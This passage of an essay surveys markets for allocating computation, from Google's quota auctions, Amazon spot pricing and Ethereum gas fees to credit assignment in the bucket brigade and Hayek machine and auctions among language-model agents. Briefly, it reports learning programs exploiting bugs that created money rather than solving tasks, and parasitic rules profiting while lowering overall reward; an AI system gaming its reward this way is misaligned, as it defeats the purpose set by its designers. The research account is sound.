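$$\text{reserve price} = \text{weight} \times \text{cost},$$

where the weight was above 1 in crowded clusters and at most 1 in uncrowded ones. Suppose a unit of processor capacity costs 10, and the weight is 1.8 in a nearly full cluster and 0.8 in a quiet one. The reserve prices are then 18 and 8. If the auction ends at exactly those prices, a team with 100 units in the full cluster can sell them, buy the same amount in the quiet one and gain 1,000 budget dollars. It should move if adapting its software costs less than that.

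Each team submitted one bid, which listed one or more bundles of resources that would suit it equally well and the most it would pay for any one of them. A program started from the reserve prices and kept raising the price of every resource for which demand exceeded supply until no shortages were left. This is close to Lange's rule, except that prices can only go up. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. Because the program stopped at the first prices that removed every shortage, the resulting allocation was not guaranteed to be the best one.

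Prices rose in the crowded clusters, and several groups moved out. Most successful bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most sales were of capacity in overused ones. Some large teams sold where prices were highest and relocated, while others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were. Stokely and colleagues attribute the difference to the engineering work needed to move, which varied from team to team. Without the market, Google would have had to decide centrally which teams should move, with limited knowledge of how much work each move required.

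This is the best evidence for Hayek's argument from inside a single organisation. The relevant knowledge was spread among the teams, and a difference in price was enough to get the right teams to act on it, or at least the ones that found it easiest. It is weaker evidence for auctions, because Google calculated the reserve prices from its own measurements of how full each cluster was, and posting those prices without any bidding might have moved many of the same teams. Stokely and colleagues note that when few teams take part, the system becomes a list of fixed prices that differ between clusters.

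The bids also became less informative. In the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.92% of the price to 0.09%. The website displayed provisional prices while bidding was open, and teams had apparently learned to bid just enough to win. A bid like this shows that the capacity is worth at least the price to the team, but not how much more.

Some teams tried to profit from one auction to the next, and Google redesigned its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates. When Google described its Borg scheduler in 2015, teams still paid for quota, but the prices came from the company's hardware planning.

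### Amazon's spot instances

Amazon began auctioning its idle servers in late 2009. These "spot instances" usually cost much less than servers at the regular "on-demand" price, but Amazon could take them back at short notice. *Deconstructing Spot Prices*, by Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues, describes how the auction would work if bids determined the price. The provider would sort the secret bids, accept as many of the highest as it had servers for, and charge every winner the same price, either the lowest winning bid or the highest losing one.

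Suppose four servers are idle and the bids are 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4 cents an hour. With no minimum price, Amazon rents out all four, at 5 or 4 cents each. If it sets a secret minimum of 8 cents, it rents out only two, at 8 cents each. A customer who sees only the price would conclude that demand is strong, although half the servers are idle.

*Deconstructing Amazon EC2 spot instance pricing* (2013) analysed published price histories and concluded that bids usually did not set the price. Most of the time, an algorithm probably drew a hidden reserve price at random from a narrow range. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda, who co-wrote the paper, told the trade publication DCD that 98% of the price histories from the first two years were consistent with this. The evidence is indirect because it comes from price patterns, not Amazon's code. If the conclusion is right, customers and researchers who used the price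 history to estimate demand were mostly studying Amazon's algorithm.

Bids did matter when servers ran out. Since winners paid the common price rather than their own bids, some customers bid far more than they expected to pay, to avoid losing their servers. Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* describes a surge in demand that used up the spare capacity for one type of server. One customer had placed several bids of $999.99, and that became the price. An Amazon employee advised customers to design software that could cope with interruptions instead of bidding this way.

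In November 2017, Amazon ended bidding for EC2 Spot instances. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017), prices would now adjust gradually, following long-term trends in supply and demand. Chelupati and Pary explain in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that prices would change over days and weeks and that customers would have fewer interruptions. InfoQ (2018) reported that prices had reached up to ten times the on-demand price under the old system and would now be capped at the on-demand price. Amazon did not publish the algorithm, so in *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* (2019), Baughman, Caton and colleagues again had to infer its properties from the prices.

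As of 2026, Amazon still sets the prices of spot capacity itself and advertises discounts of up to 90%, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing*.

A price that moves over weeks cannot ration servers during an hour-long shortage. Amazon takes servers back during such shortages, and a customer with urgent work can no longer keep a spot server by outbidding a customer with trivial work. But the urgent customer can pay the on-demand price for a server that Amazon won't take back, which is much like the buy-it-now price that Mirage's designers proposed. The two posted prices therefore partly replace the auction, and customers only have to decide whether they can tolerate an interruption. However, the cloud company Rackspace introduced an auction for spot capacity in 2024, according to its *History of Spot Instances*.

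### Ethereum's price for every instruction

Ethereum charges for computation in more detail than any of these systems. Every machine that checks the network repeats every program's work, and no general method can tell in advance whether a program will ever stop. So each instruction uses a fixed amount of "gas", which the user pays for. An addition uses 3 units, a simple payment 21,000, and storing a new value more than 20,000. If a program runs out of gas, the network stops it and undoes its changes but keeps the fee.

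Developers, not traders, set these amounts, and they have made damaging mistakes. In 2016, attackers filled blocks with an instruction that looked up the size of another program's code. It used only 20 units of gas but required a slow read from disk, so the attackers slowed the whole network at little cost. The developers then raised the charge to 700 units.

The price of a unit of gas does respond to demand. Since August 2021, most of it has been a base fee that follows the rule in EIP-1559. If the last block had a base fee of $b$ and used $g$ units of gas, and the target is $T$, then the next base fee is

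$$b' = b\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{g - T}{T}\right).$$

A block can hold at most twice the target, so the fee changes by at most an eighth per block. By the end of 2025, the limit was 60 million units and the target was 30 million. Suppose the base fee is 2 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, the network's currency) and a block uses 45 million units. That is 50% more than the target, so the fee rises by a sixteenth, to 2.125 gwei. A full block would have raised it to 2.25 gwei, and an empty one would have lowered it to 1.75. Blocks come every 12 seconds, so if they stay full, the fee doubles in a little over a minute and increases tenfold in about four minutes.

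This is the planner's price-update rule, with excess demand measured as a fraction of the target, and it can overshoot in the same way. If a 1% increase in the fee reduces demand by $\varepsilon$%, a small error in the fee shrinks by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon/8$ per block. The fee overshoots if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 8, and the swings grow if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 16. Users who can easily wait for a cheaper block might be that sensitive for short periods.

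The network destroys the base fee instead of paying it to whoever assembles the block. Otherwise, block producers could secretly refund part of it to favoured users, and the fee would no longer be a real price. Users can add a tip, and those who need an early place in a block still bid against each other for it.

Because a single gas price covers processor time, storage and network capacity together, a rush for one makes the others more expensive too. In March 2024, Ethereum introduced a separate base fee for the bulk data posted by secondary networks that bundle many users' transactions. That fee stayed at practically zero for long periods because demand was below the target and the rule kept lowering it. An upgrade in December 2025 effectively set a reserve price by tying this fee to the ordinary base fee, so that it could not fall so far.

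### Why markets had not caught on

While Mirage was running, several of the people behind it tried to explain why so few systems like it existed. In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues argue that research on pricing computer time faded after the 1960s because the schemes were complicated and their benefits small. Most shared computers then had one owner and cooperative users. The researchers thought markets deserved another try because, by 2005, there were systems with many self-interested users, more demand than supply and no committee to choose between jobs.

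They expected four difficulties:

- A community has to decide openly what it wants from the allocation, for example the greatest total value or some protection for small projects.
- Sellers have to divide up resources that are useful only in combination, such as memory and processor time.
- Buyers have to predict what they will need.
- Buyers also have to put a value on it, in a currency that is worth something to them.

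They did not expect the details of the market itself to be the main obstacle. For the currency, they suggested trying real money.

The cases fit parts of this diagnosis better than others.

| System | Did users have separate interests? | Did budgets matter to them? | What came after the auction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawn | No, experimenters ran test programs | No, tasks bid all they had | Shares in proportion to funding |
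| Mirage | Yes, rival research projects | Yes, especially before deadlines | Nothing simpler by 2008 |
| Bellagio | Yes, rival research projects | Hardly, since there were free shares | The free shares and a reservation service |
| Google | Partly, as teams in one company | Yes, some teams traded for profit | Quota at prices from hardware planning |
| Amazon | Yes, separate customers | Yes, real money | Prices set by Amazon |
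| Ethereum | Yes, strangers | Yes, real money | A base fee set by formula, plus tips |

Shneidman and colleagues seem to have been right that bidding is too burdensome for users. Mirage's users rarely revised their bids, and many of PlanetLab's never bid. Amazon and Ethereum moved to systems where users can look up a price and decide whether to pay it, which is much easier than guessing what others will bid.

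They were probably wrong about the importance of real money. Mirage's currency was worthless outside the testbed, but people schemed to save it because it was the only way to get sensors. Bellagio's similar currency failed because users could get most of what they needed without it. So a budget seems to matter when it buys something scarce that the user can't get otherwise, whether or not the money is real. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to run a market inside a single system, where all money is virtual. Real money also didn't keep the auctions at Amazon and Ethereum from failing.

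They also underestimated how much the details of auction design mattered. The length of Mirage's calendar determined whether anyone could run an experiment longer than two hours, and its shortcut for choosing winners let a user take all 97 of the more popular sensors at a lower hourly rate than a rival had offered. These design errors did more visible damage than any difficulty in valuing sensors.

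In the four cases where a simpler rule replaced an auction that people or programs had really used, the replacement kept something that advocates of markets wanted. Spawn's successor kept budgets, and Google, Amazon and Ethereum kept prices that reflect scarcity to some extent, but stopped letting bids alone determine them. This only partly supports the third position on how to find prices, because that position relies on honest reports from programs that have no stake in the outcome. By contrast, Google's teams, Amazon's customers and Ethereum's users economise because they pay the price.

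## Whether payments can teach a system which part should act

Google's teams and Mirage's users already knew roughly what they wanted, so the market only had to divide up the machines. Payments might also teach a system which of its parts are worth running. If a program solves a problem in a hundred steps, its designer needs to work out how much each step contributed, which is called the credit assignment problem. A chess program that loses at move 40 may have made its mistake at move 12, and the result alone doesn't show which move was at fault.

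A market offers a simple way to measure each part's contribution. A mill that buys grain for 60 and sells flour for 75 has added 15 in value, and the miller doesn't need to know what the bread will sell for. Likewise, if each part of a program buys the unfinished job from the part before it and sells it to the next, its profit should measure the value it added.

### Passing the reward back along a chain

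In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland applied this idea to classifier systems, which consist of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a balance. Rules whose conditions hold bid a fraction of their balances for the right to act, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. The rule that acts last collects the reward. Holland called the method a bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

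Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, and C's action earns 100. Each rule starts with nothing and bids half its balance. No rule acts before A, so A pays its bid to the system.

| After round | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 137.5 | 187.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 162.5 | 193.8 |
| 6 | 131.3 | 178.1 | 196.9 |
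| 10 | 189.1 | 197.9 | 199.8 |

In round 2, C pays half of its 100 to B and then earns another 100. In round 3, B has something to pay A. All three balances approach 200, where each rule pays 100 and receives 100. Each bid is then an estimate of the reward that the rule's action leads to, even though only C receives that reward directly.

Suppose rule D competes with B, but its action never leads to a reward. If D has a balance of 240, it outbids B once, pays 120 to A and gets nothing back. Its next bid is 60, so B wins.

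A central program can do much the same calculation without money. It keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each situation. After every step, it moves the old situation's entry towards the sum of the new situation's entry and any reward received. Many methods of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) work this way, and *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) notes that these methods share some properties with the bucket brigade. The table's entries are closely related to shadow prices. The bucket brigade alone therefore gives no reason to prefer traders to a planner.

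### Why long chains fail

The bucket brigade is slow because money moves back by at most one rule per round. If each rule bids half its balance, the first rule in a chain of 100 receives nothing for 99 rounds and takes 199 to reach half its final balance. If each rule bids a tenth, reaching that halfway point takes about 1,000 rounds. Until then, the system has little evidence that the first rule is useful and may discard it. A patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, describes a way to speed this up by monitoring which rules pay each other and creating extra rules to carry rewards back to the early ones.

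Losses also add up. If every rule pays a tax of 1 each time it acts, the price falls by 1 with each step back from the reward, and a chain of 100 rules leaves nothing for the first one.

Some classifier systems also choose the winner at random, with higher bids having better odds. If the right rule bids 9 at every step and a wrong one bids 1, the right rule wins every step of a ten-step chain 35% of the time, and every step of a 100-step chain fewer than 3 times in 100,000. Random choice did little harm in lottery scheduling, where tasks were independent and a task that lost a draw only waited longer, but in a chain, one wrong winner can ruin the final result.

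*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) identifies a more basic fault in Holland's classifier systems. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so no rule clearly owns it. Suppose rule C, acting alone, earns 100 every time. Rule D then becomes active alongside C and spoils half the attempts. The average reward falls to 50, which the two rules split equally. If D bids less than 25, it makes a profit while reducing the system's average reward by 50 a round. Baum and Durdanovic see the same lack of property rights in Eurisko, an earlier learning program that became known for its parasitic rules. They report that classifier systems rarely formed stable chains of more than a few rules.

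### Property and the conservation of money

Eric Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, a population of small programs that trade under stricter rules. According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), the market price of using a program comes to approximate the future reward from using it, and the market selects the program with the highest estimated reward to act next.

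The later version by Baum and Durdanovic works like this:

1. Each program simulates its actions on the current situation and computes a number, roughly what the resulting situation is worth. It bids that number or its whole balance, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and then owns the entire problem. It alone may act, collect any reward and sell to the next winner.
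3. A program with more than ten times the starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's profits.
4. The system charges a tiny tax on computation and deletes any program whose balance falls below its starting capital.

Baum and Durdanovic took two principles from Miller and Drexler: everything has an owner who can refuse to sell, and money is conserved, so whatever one program pays, another receives. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

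These principles should keep out newcomers that don't help. Suppose an existing program bids 60 for a situation because it can turn that situation into one that sells for 60. A newcomer whose result would sell for 70 can bid 65 and make 5. If its result would sell for only 50, it has to pay more than 60 to get the job and loses more than 10. So if prices are accurate, a new program can make money only by increasing what the system earns from outside.

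The main test was Blocks World. The system has to copy a stack of coloured blocks onto another stack, one block at a time, with two further stacks as working space. It gets a reward only if it declares the copy finished and the copy is perfect. Training started with single blocks and moved on to taller stacks as the system improved. After about a week on a 450 MHz computer, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8 blocks. Hundreds of programs acted in sequence, each making tens of moves, and the payments kept this sequence working even though the reward came only at the end.

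The programs specialised without being told to. A few cleared wrong blocks off the target stack, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and others declared the job finished. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the auction usually picked whichever program would make the most progress.

The 200-block result relied on a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks. But a neural network with the same function reached only 8, so the function doesn't explain the whole difference.

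Breaking either principle made the system fail. More than once, bugs let programs create money, and the programs quickly learned to exploit this instead of solving problems. When taxes removed money too fast, the population decayed into essentially random programs. When Baum and Durdanovic chose winners by lottery, which made ownership insecure, the system never got past six blocks even with the hint. This is strong evidence that the two principles matter in this design, since the same system worked when both were in place. It is weaker evidence that markets beat central learning, because the rival methods are from 2000 or earlier.

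The Hayek machine also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in a commercial sliding-car game across several runs, although never more than nine in one run. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, but got stuck when the next useful sequence of moves became too long for random mutation to find. Prices can favour a good program once it exists, but something has to produce it first. Baum and Durdanovic tried paying programs for creating other successful programs. After a week, these creators outperformed a control by 30–50%, but they ran so slowly that the system did no better overall than the simpler version.

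### Honest bids and clones

Programs in the Hayek machine pay what they bid, so even a program that knows exactly what a job is worth gains by bidding less than that. The program that sold it the job is then paid too little, and the error passes back through the earlier sales. Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that any such scheme leads to the best overall behaviour, so they set out to supply one using second-price auctions.

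In their system, each agent can perform one kind of action, and the agents bid for the right to act on the current situation. Let $r$ be the immediate reward from an agent's action, $b'$ the highest bid for the situation it produces, and $m$ the highest rival bid for the current one. If we ignore any discount on later rewards, winning yields

$$(r + b') - m.$$

This is the formula $v - m$ for a single second-price auction, except that the value $v$ now depends on what later agents will bid. If every agent bids the total reward that its action leads to, assuming the best choices afterwards, the agent with the best action always bids highest. Chang and colleagues prove that such bidding is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its bids while the others keep theirs.

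Bidding honestly is no longer always an agent's best strategy regardless of what the others do, because the value of a job to the agent depends on whether later bids make sense. The second-price rule also creates a problem that a single auction doesn't have. Suppose C can earn 80 from the last step and its only rival can earn 30, so C bids 80 and pays 30. The problem is deciding how much B, which sold C the job, should receive.

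If B receives 80, the system has to supply the missing 50 every time. C could also bid 500 and still pay only 30, which would make B's work look worth 500. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. If B instead receives the 30 that C pays, money is conserved, but B's work looks worth 50 less than it is. B may then lose to an agent that leads to a situation worth only 40.

The proposed solution gives every agent an exact clone. C's clone also bids 80, so C pays 80 and B receives 80. The highest and second-highest bids are now the same, which removes both the subsidy and the undervaluation.

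Clones should also make a second kind of failure less likely. Suppose an action is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The worse agent wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to take its place, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Clones do not rule this out in theory, since the same thing can happen if every clone bids 0. But they discourage such bids while agents are learning, because an agent that bids too high or too low has a close competitor.

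Experiments on small problems mostly agreed with the theory. In one, the agents had to move right along a row of positions to earn 0.8 at the end. They failed to find the best behaviour without clones. They learned fastest, and bid close to the true values, when there were clones and sellers received exactly what buyers paid. In versions that did not conserve money, agents that moved left outbid agents that moved right. When Chang and colleagues switched the reward in a navigation task from a green goal to a blue one, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. They suggest this is because separate agents can adjust without disturbing each other, but regard the evidence as preliminary.

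Exact clones compete each other's profits down to zero, so no independent company would want to provide one. But if one owner runs the whole system, the owner can copy agents at will, and the agents don't need profits to take part. Chang and colleagues' result is therefore a better argument for markets inside one system than for markets between independent companies. It proves that a market can match the best overall policy, but not that a market can do better than a central learner that finds the same policy.

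### Bidding on promises

An auction can also settle whose advice to follow on one decision. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses such an auction to define rational choice for an agent that can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. The standard theory assumes that the agent can, so an agent offered a bet on a remote digit of π is supposed to compute the digit, which may be impossible in practice.

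Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting even though the hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects. The agent may continue rejecting such a hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

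Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding a first-price auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the winner's recommendation, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis therefore breaks even if it predicts rewards accurately and runs out of money if it overestimates them.

Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. In one version, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so none is permanently ruined. But the amount paid out per round shrinks towards zero, and so does its effect on the agent's estimates. The allowance is a controlled exception to Baum's rule against creating money.

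Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. Hypothesis 1 always recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.9. A second hypothesis recommends the sure option and correctly predicts 0.6. Once the second hypothesis has saved 0.6, hypothesis 1 must pay at least that much to win. If the digits behave like coin tosses, hypothesis 1 gets back 0.5 on average and so loses an average of at least 0.1 per test. Its allowances over a million rounds add up to about 14.4, so it can afford around 144 tests at most. In nearly all the other rounds, the agent takes the 0.6.

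Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent will eventually do at least as well, on average, as any option whose payoff an efficient program can guarantee. But the result holds only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward from the current decision. It also needs somewhat more computing power than any of the hypotheses it considers. The paper leaves open whether the theory can help people build better systems.

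None of the hypotheses is a trader in Miller and Drexler's sense, because none adjusts its promises to make money. A hypothesis's balance could also be called a score, since it combines a record of how well the hypothesis has kept its promises with a rule for how often to try it again.

### Selection among language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. All agents use the same underlying model and differ only in their written instructions, which specify when to offer to act and what to do. The willing agent with the highest bid acts and pays that bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents also pay rent. Rich agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves, and the system replaces bankrupt ones with corrected or different versions.

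Unlike in the Hayek machine, an agent's bid never changes, however promising the situation is. Each new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor at the first step where it could act, so the system has to try it at least once. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that these agents are not really economic actors, since they don't adjust what they do to make a profit.

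Several of the strong headline results come from the best run. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could write only short answers improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model without restrictions. Averaged over runs, the economy scored 43.9%, below the unrestricted model. On a test of scientific research questions, the economy scored 20.0% in its best run and 8.5% on average, while a rival method scored 5.0% and 1.8% respectively. The economy had a clearer but smaller advantage on a chip-design task. Its designs scored 39.3 on a measure that combines energy and delay, where lower is better, while a single agent using the same model scored 43.1.

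Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on financial research:

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without new versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

On average, removing the auctions lowered performance by 4.5 points, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by 19 or more. So most of the improvement seems to come from rewriting the agents' instructions, not from letting them bid for each step. Payments may still contribute indirectly, because balances determine which agents survive and which the system copies.

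When Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to such an economy, it multiplied briefly and then fell back to a single copy, while some of the specialists grew to between five and eight copies. Its instructions had become long and general, while the specialists' instructions had become more precise.

### Buying and reselling unfinished work

Gemp and colleagues at Google let the agents learn how to bid. An agent buys a task in its current state, such as a question with the evidence gathered so far, adds something to it, and resells the result. Its profit is the resale price minus the purchase price and the cost of running its model. The last agent gets the reward for a correct answer instead of a resale price.

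The language models don't change. Each agent also has a small trainable program that estimates what the current state is worth to it and decides how far below that value to bid. An agent that expects to resell for 50 cents and to spend 2 cents on computing values the task at 48 cents. If it bids 90% of that and wins, it pays 43.2 cents and expects to make 4.8 cents. Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price rule because it needs neither clones nor a subsidy. The seller receives what the buyer bids, and buyers can still make a profit.

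But the first-price rule fails when a step has only one possible buyer. Gemp and colleagues showed this in a simulated network of translators, where a finished translation earned $1. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. If only one agent could use the Spanish text, it learned to bid almost nothing for it. The agent that had translated from French then couldn't cover its costs and dropped out. Its exit left other steps with a single buyer, and those buyers cut their bids too, until the network stopped working. A second-price auction didn't solve this, because the only bidder paid nothing and the platform had to give the seller $0.88 to keep the chain going.

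Here a single buyer pays too little, whereas in Dai's example a single seller charged too much. In both cases, the part that keeps the money has no incentive to account for the effect on the rest of the system. An owner could fix this by merging the two steps, which would be Coase's solution, or by requiring the buyer to pay its honest estimate.

Gemp and colleagues also fixed the problem by adding competing agents that could do the same step at a cost up to 50% higher or lower. Bids rose, money flowed back along the chain, and the agents found the cheap route through Spanish again. Only two of the four bidding methods kept the network working with two agents per step, but all four did with four agents. One of the methods that failed with two agents bid randomly around its estimate of the winning price, so it lost half its auctions even when the estimate was perfect.

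### How much lowered bids can cost

With first-price bidding, the best agent can still lose because it bids too far below its value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Gemp and colleagues' paper, bounds how much value this can waste. The price of anarchy is the value an auction produces in its worst equilibrium, as a share of the best possible value. For first-price auctions, it is known to be at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. If the bidders' values are independent, it is at least 86.5%.

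Trivedi and colleagues prove that strong rivals improve the guarantee. If at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the average top value, the auction achieves at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}$$

of the best possible value. With $\alpha$ at one half, this is about 82%. The reason is that competition between the two keeps the winning bid at or above the floor. Since bidders don't bid more than a task is worth to them, the winner's value must be at least that high too.

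The guarantee weakens quickly if a strong rival is sometimes missing. Suppose several bidders reach 90% of the average top value, but only nine times out of ten. With two such bidders, the guarantee falls back to 63%. It is about 74% with four and 84% with 16. These are worst cases, and losses were often much smaller when Trivedi and colleagues simulated strategic bidders using data on real language models. The platform can also enter its own model as a competitor, which works like a reserve price. But the bounds cover only a single auction for each request, and in a chain of auctions, a wrong winner at one step changes what is for sale at the next.

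### Results on news and mathematics, and the central assessor

Gemp and colleagues' main test with real language models was a research task built from 1,000 invented corporate and scientific controversies. Because the events were fictional, no model could answer from memory. The documents were split among four collections, each with two competing search agents, and further agents wrote the final answers. For comparison, a single controller ran the same searches itself. A second test, HotpotQA, required agents to combine facts from different paragraphs. The costs below are per task, in US cents:

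| Task | Market of small models | Controller, same small model | Controller, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News research | 73.4% at 0.102 | 48.4% at 0.035 | 78.8% at 1.060 |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% at 0.344 | 84.8% at 0.042 | 91.2% at 1.677 |

On the news task, the market closed 82% of the gap between the small and large models at about a tenth of the large model's cost. On HotpotQA, it was no more accurate than the small controller and cost eight times as much.

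On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, agents bid to propose a solution, check it, improve it or submit it. The submitting agent's bid works as a stopping rule, because the system continues working only if another agent outbids it. The market solved 74.8% of the problems. A model instructed to decide when a solution needed more work solved 72.6% at a similar cost. Always improving the solution twice solved 71.8%, with about seven times as many improvement steps as the market. The market's lead was small but statistically significant.

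It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the market. The bidding programs trained on these tasks, while the controllers had only written instructions. The market also depends on a central assessor, a language model that reads the goal and the work so far. On the news task, the assessor scores every agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next. It is instructed to give the answer-writing agents 0 or 1 until the necessary facts have been found, and high scores to the agents that can find them.

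The agents' bids on the news task depend almost entirely on these scores, so much of the knowledge about which agent should act next comes from a central program. The market's contribution is to turn that program's scores into prices. Gemp and colleagues' results on the news task don't include a useful comparison, with a controller that simply runs whichever agent has the highest score.

The prices did matter. When agents learned to bid by a different method, which compared each profit with the agent's recent average, the market scored only 40.0% on the news task, less than the single controller. As competition reduced profits, even winning bids earned less than that average, so the method treated them as mistakes and the agents kept bidding too little.

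The limitations Gemp and colleagues list for their system include its use of an assessor, its restriction to one step at a time, and its need for competitors. They have not tested the system against collusion. They added the assessor partly to get the market started, and trained separate bidding programs because language models estimate their own chances of success poorly. The assessor accounted for almost half of the market's cost on the news task and about 94% on HotpotQA.

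## Whether programs can judge what their own work is worth

Without an assessor like the one that Gemp and colleagues added, bidders in a task auction have to predict for themselves whether they can do a job and what it will cost. Early task auctions asked for much less. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a program that needs help acts as a manager:

1. It broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, states what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
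2. Idle programs compare the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which may split it up and announce the parts in turn.

In Smith's example, a network of sensors tracks vehicles, and a bid lists a sensor's position and type. A program can look up these facts about itself, so it has little to get wrong. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that FIPA, a standards body for software agents, standardised Smith's protocol, but warns that bidding needs more thought for language models, whose tasks have uncertain outcomes.

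Thomas Malone's Enterprise, which Miller and Drexler criticised for bidding without prices, already required machines to make predictions. Idle machines bid their estimated completion times, and the earliest estimate won. If machine X needs 10 minutes for a task and machine Y needs 12, and both underestimate by half, they bid 5 and 6 and X still wins. If only Y underestimates by half, Y wins and the task takes two minutes longer than necessary. So an error that all bidders share in proportion doesn't change the winner, and an error by one bidder can delay the task only by the difference between the machines' actual times. That difference can be large. If Y needs an hour but bids 6 minutes, the task takes 50 minutes longer than necessary.

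A slow workstation still finishes its task, but a language model may fail altogether. Its bid therefore has to reflect its chance of success as well as its costs.

### The break-even bid

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models can make such bids. In their setup, an agent receives a payment $b$ if it completes a task and pays a penalty if it fails. Either way, it pays for its tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. If its chance of success is $p$, its expected profit is

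$$p\,b - (1 - p) \times \text{penalty} - \text{token cost}.$$

Setting this to zero gives the lowest payment at which the job is worth taking:

$$b = \frac{\text{token cost} + \text{penalty} \times (1 - p)}{p}.$$

Each simulated auction has one bidder and a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the agent bids less than the limit, it gets the task and is paid the limit. The penalty for failure is $2. As in a second-price auction, the bid affects whether the agent wins but not what it receives, so the best bid is the break-even price.

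We can see the cost of a wrong forecast by comparing three agents that each succeed 80% of the time, spend $0.10 on tokens per task, and differ only in the chance of success they state.

| Stated chance | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | $0.63 | 38% | 5.6 cents |
| 93% (overconfident) | $0.26 | 74% | 0.2 cents |
| 63% (underconfident) | $1.33 | 0% | 0 |

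The overconfident agent takes all jobs that pay between 26 and 63 cents and loses money on them. When a job pays 30 cents, for example, it loses an average of 26 cents. The underconfident agent never works. Under these rules, no agent that estimates its chance of success at two thirds or less can win, even if its tokens are free, because it would have to bid at least $1.

Misjudging the token cost matters less here. If the honest agent expected to spend 2 cents instead of 10, its bid would fall only from 63 cents to 53.

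### Six models and 93 coding tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that check a solution automatically. The six models came out in the second half of 2025. Each model read a task, stated its chance of solving it in one attempt and estimated how many tokens it would need. The simulation turned these forecasts into bids. Profits are in cents per task, and the last column shows what the model would have earned if it had correctly predicted which tasks it could solve.

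| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens expected | Tokens used | Profit | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 6.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 30.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 0.6 | 38.5 |
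| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 0.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 5.0 | 37.5 |

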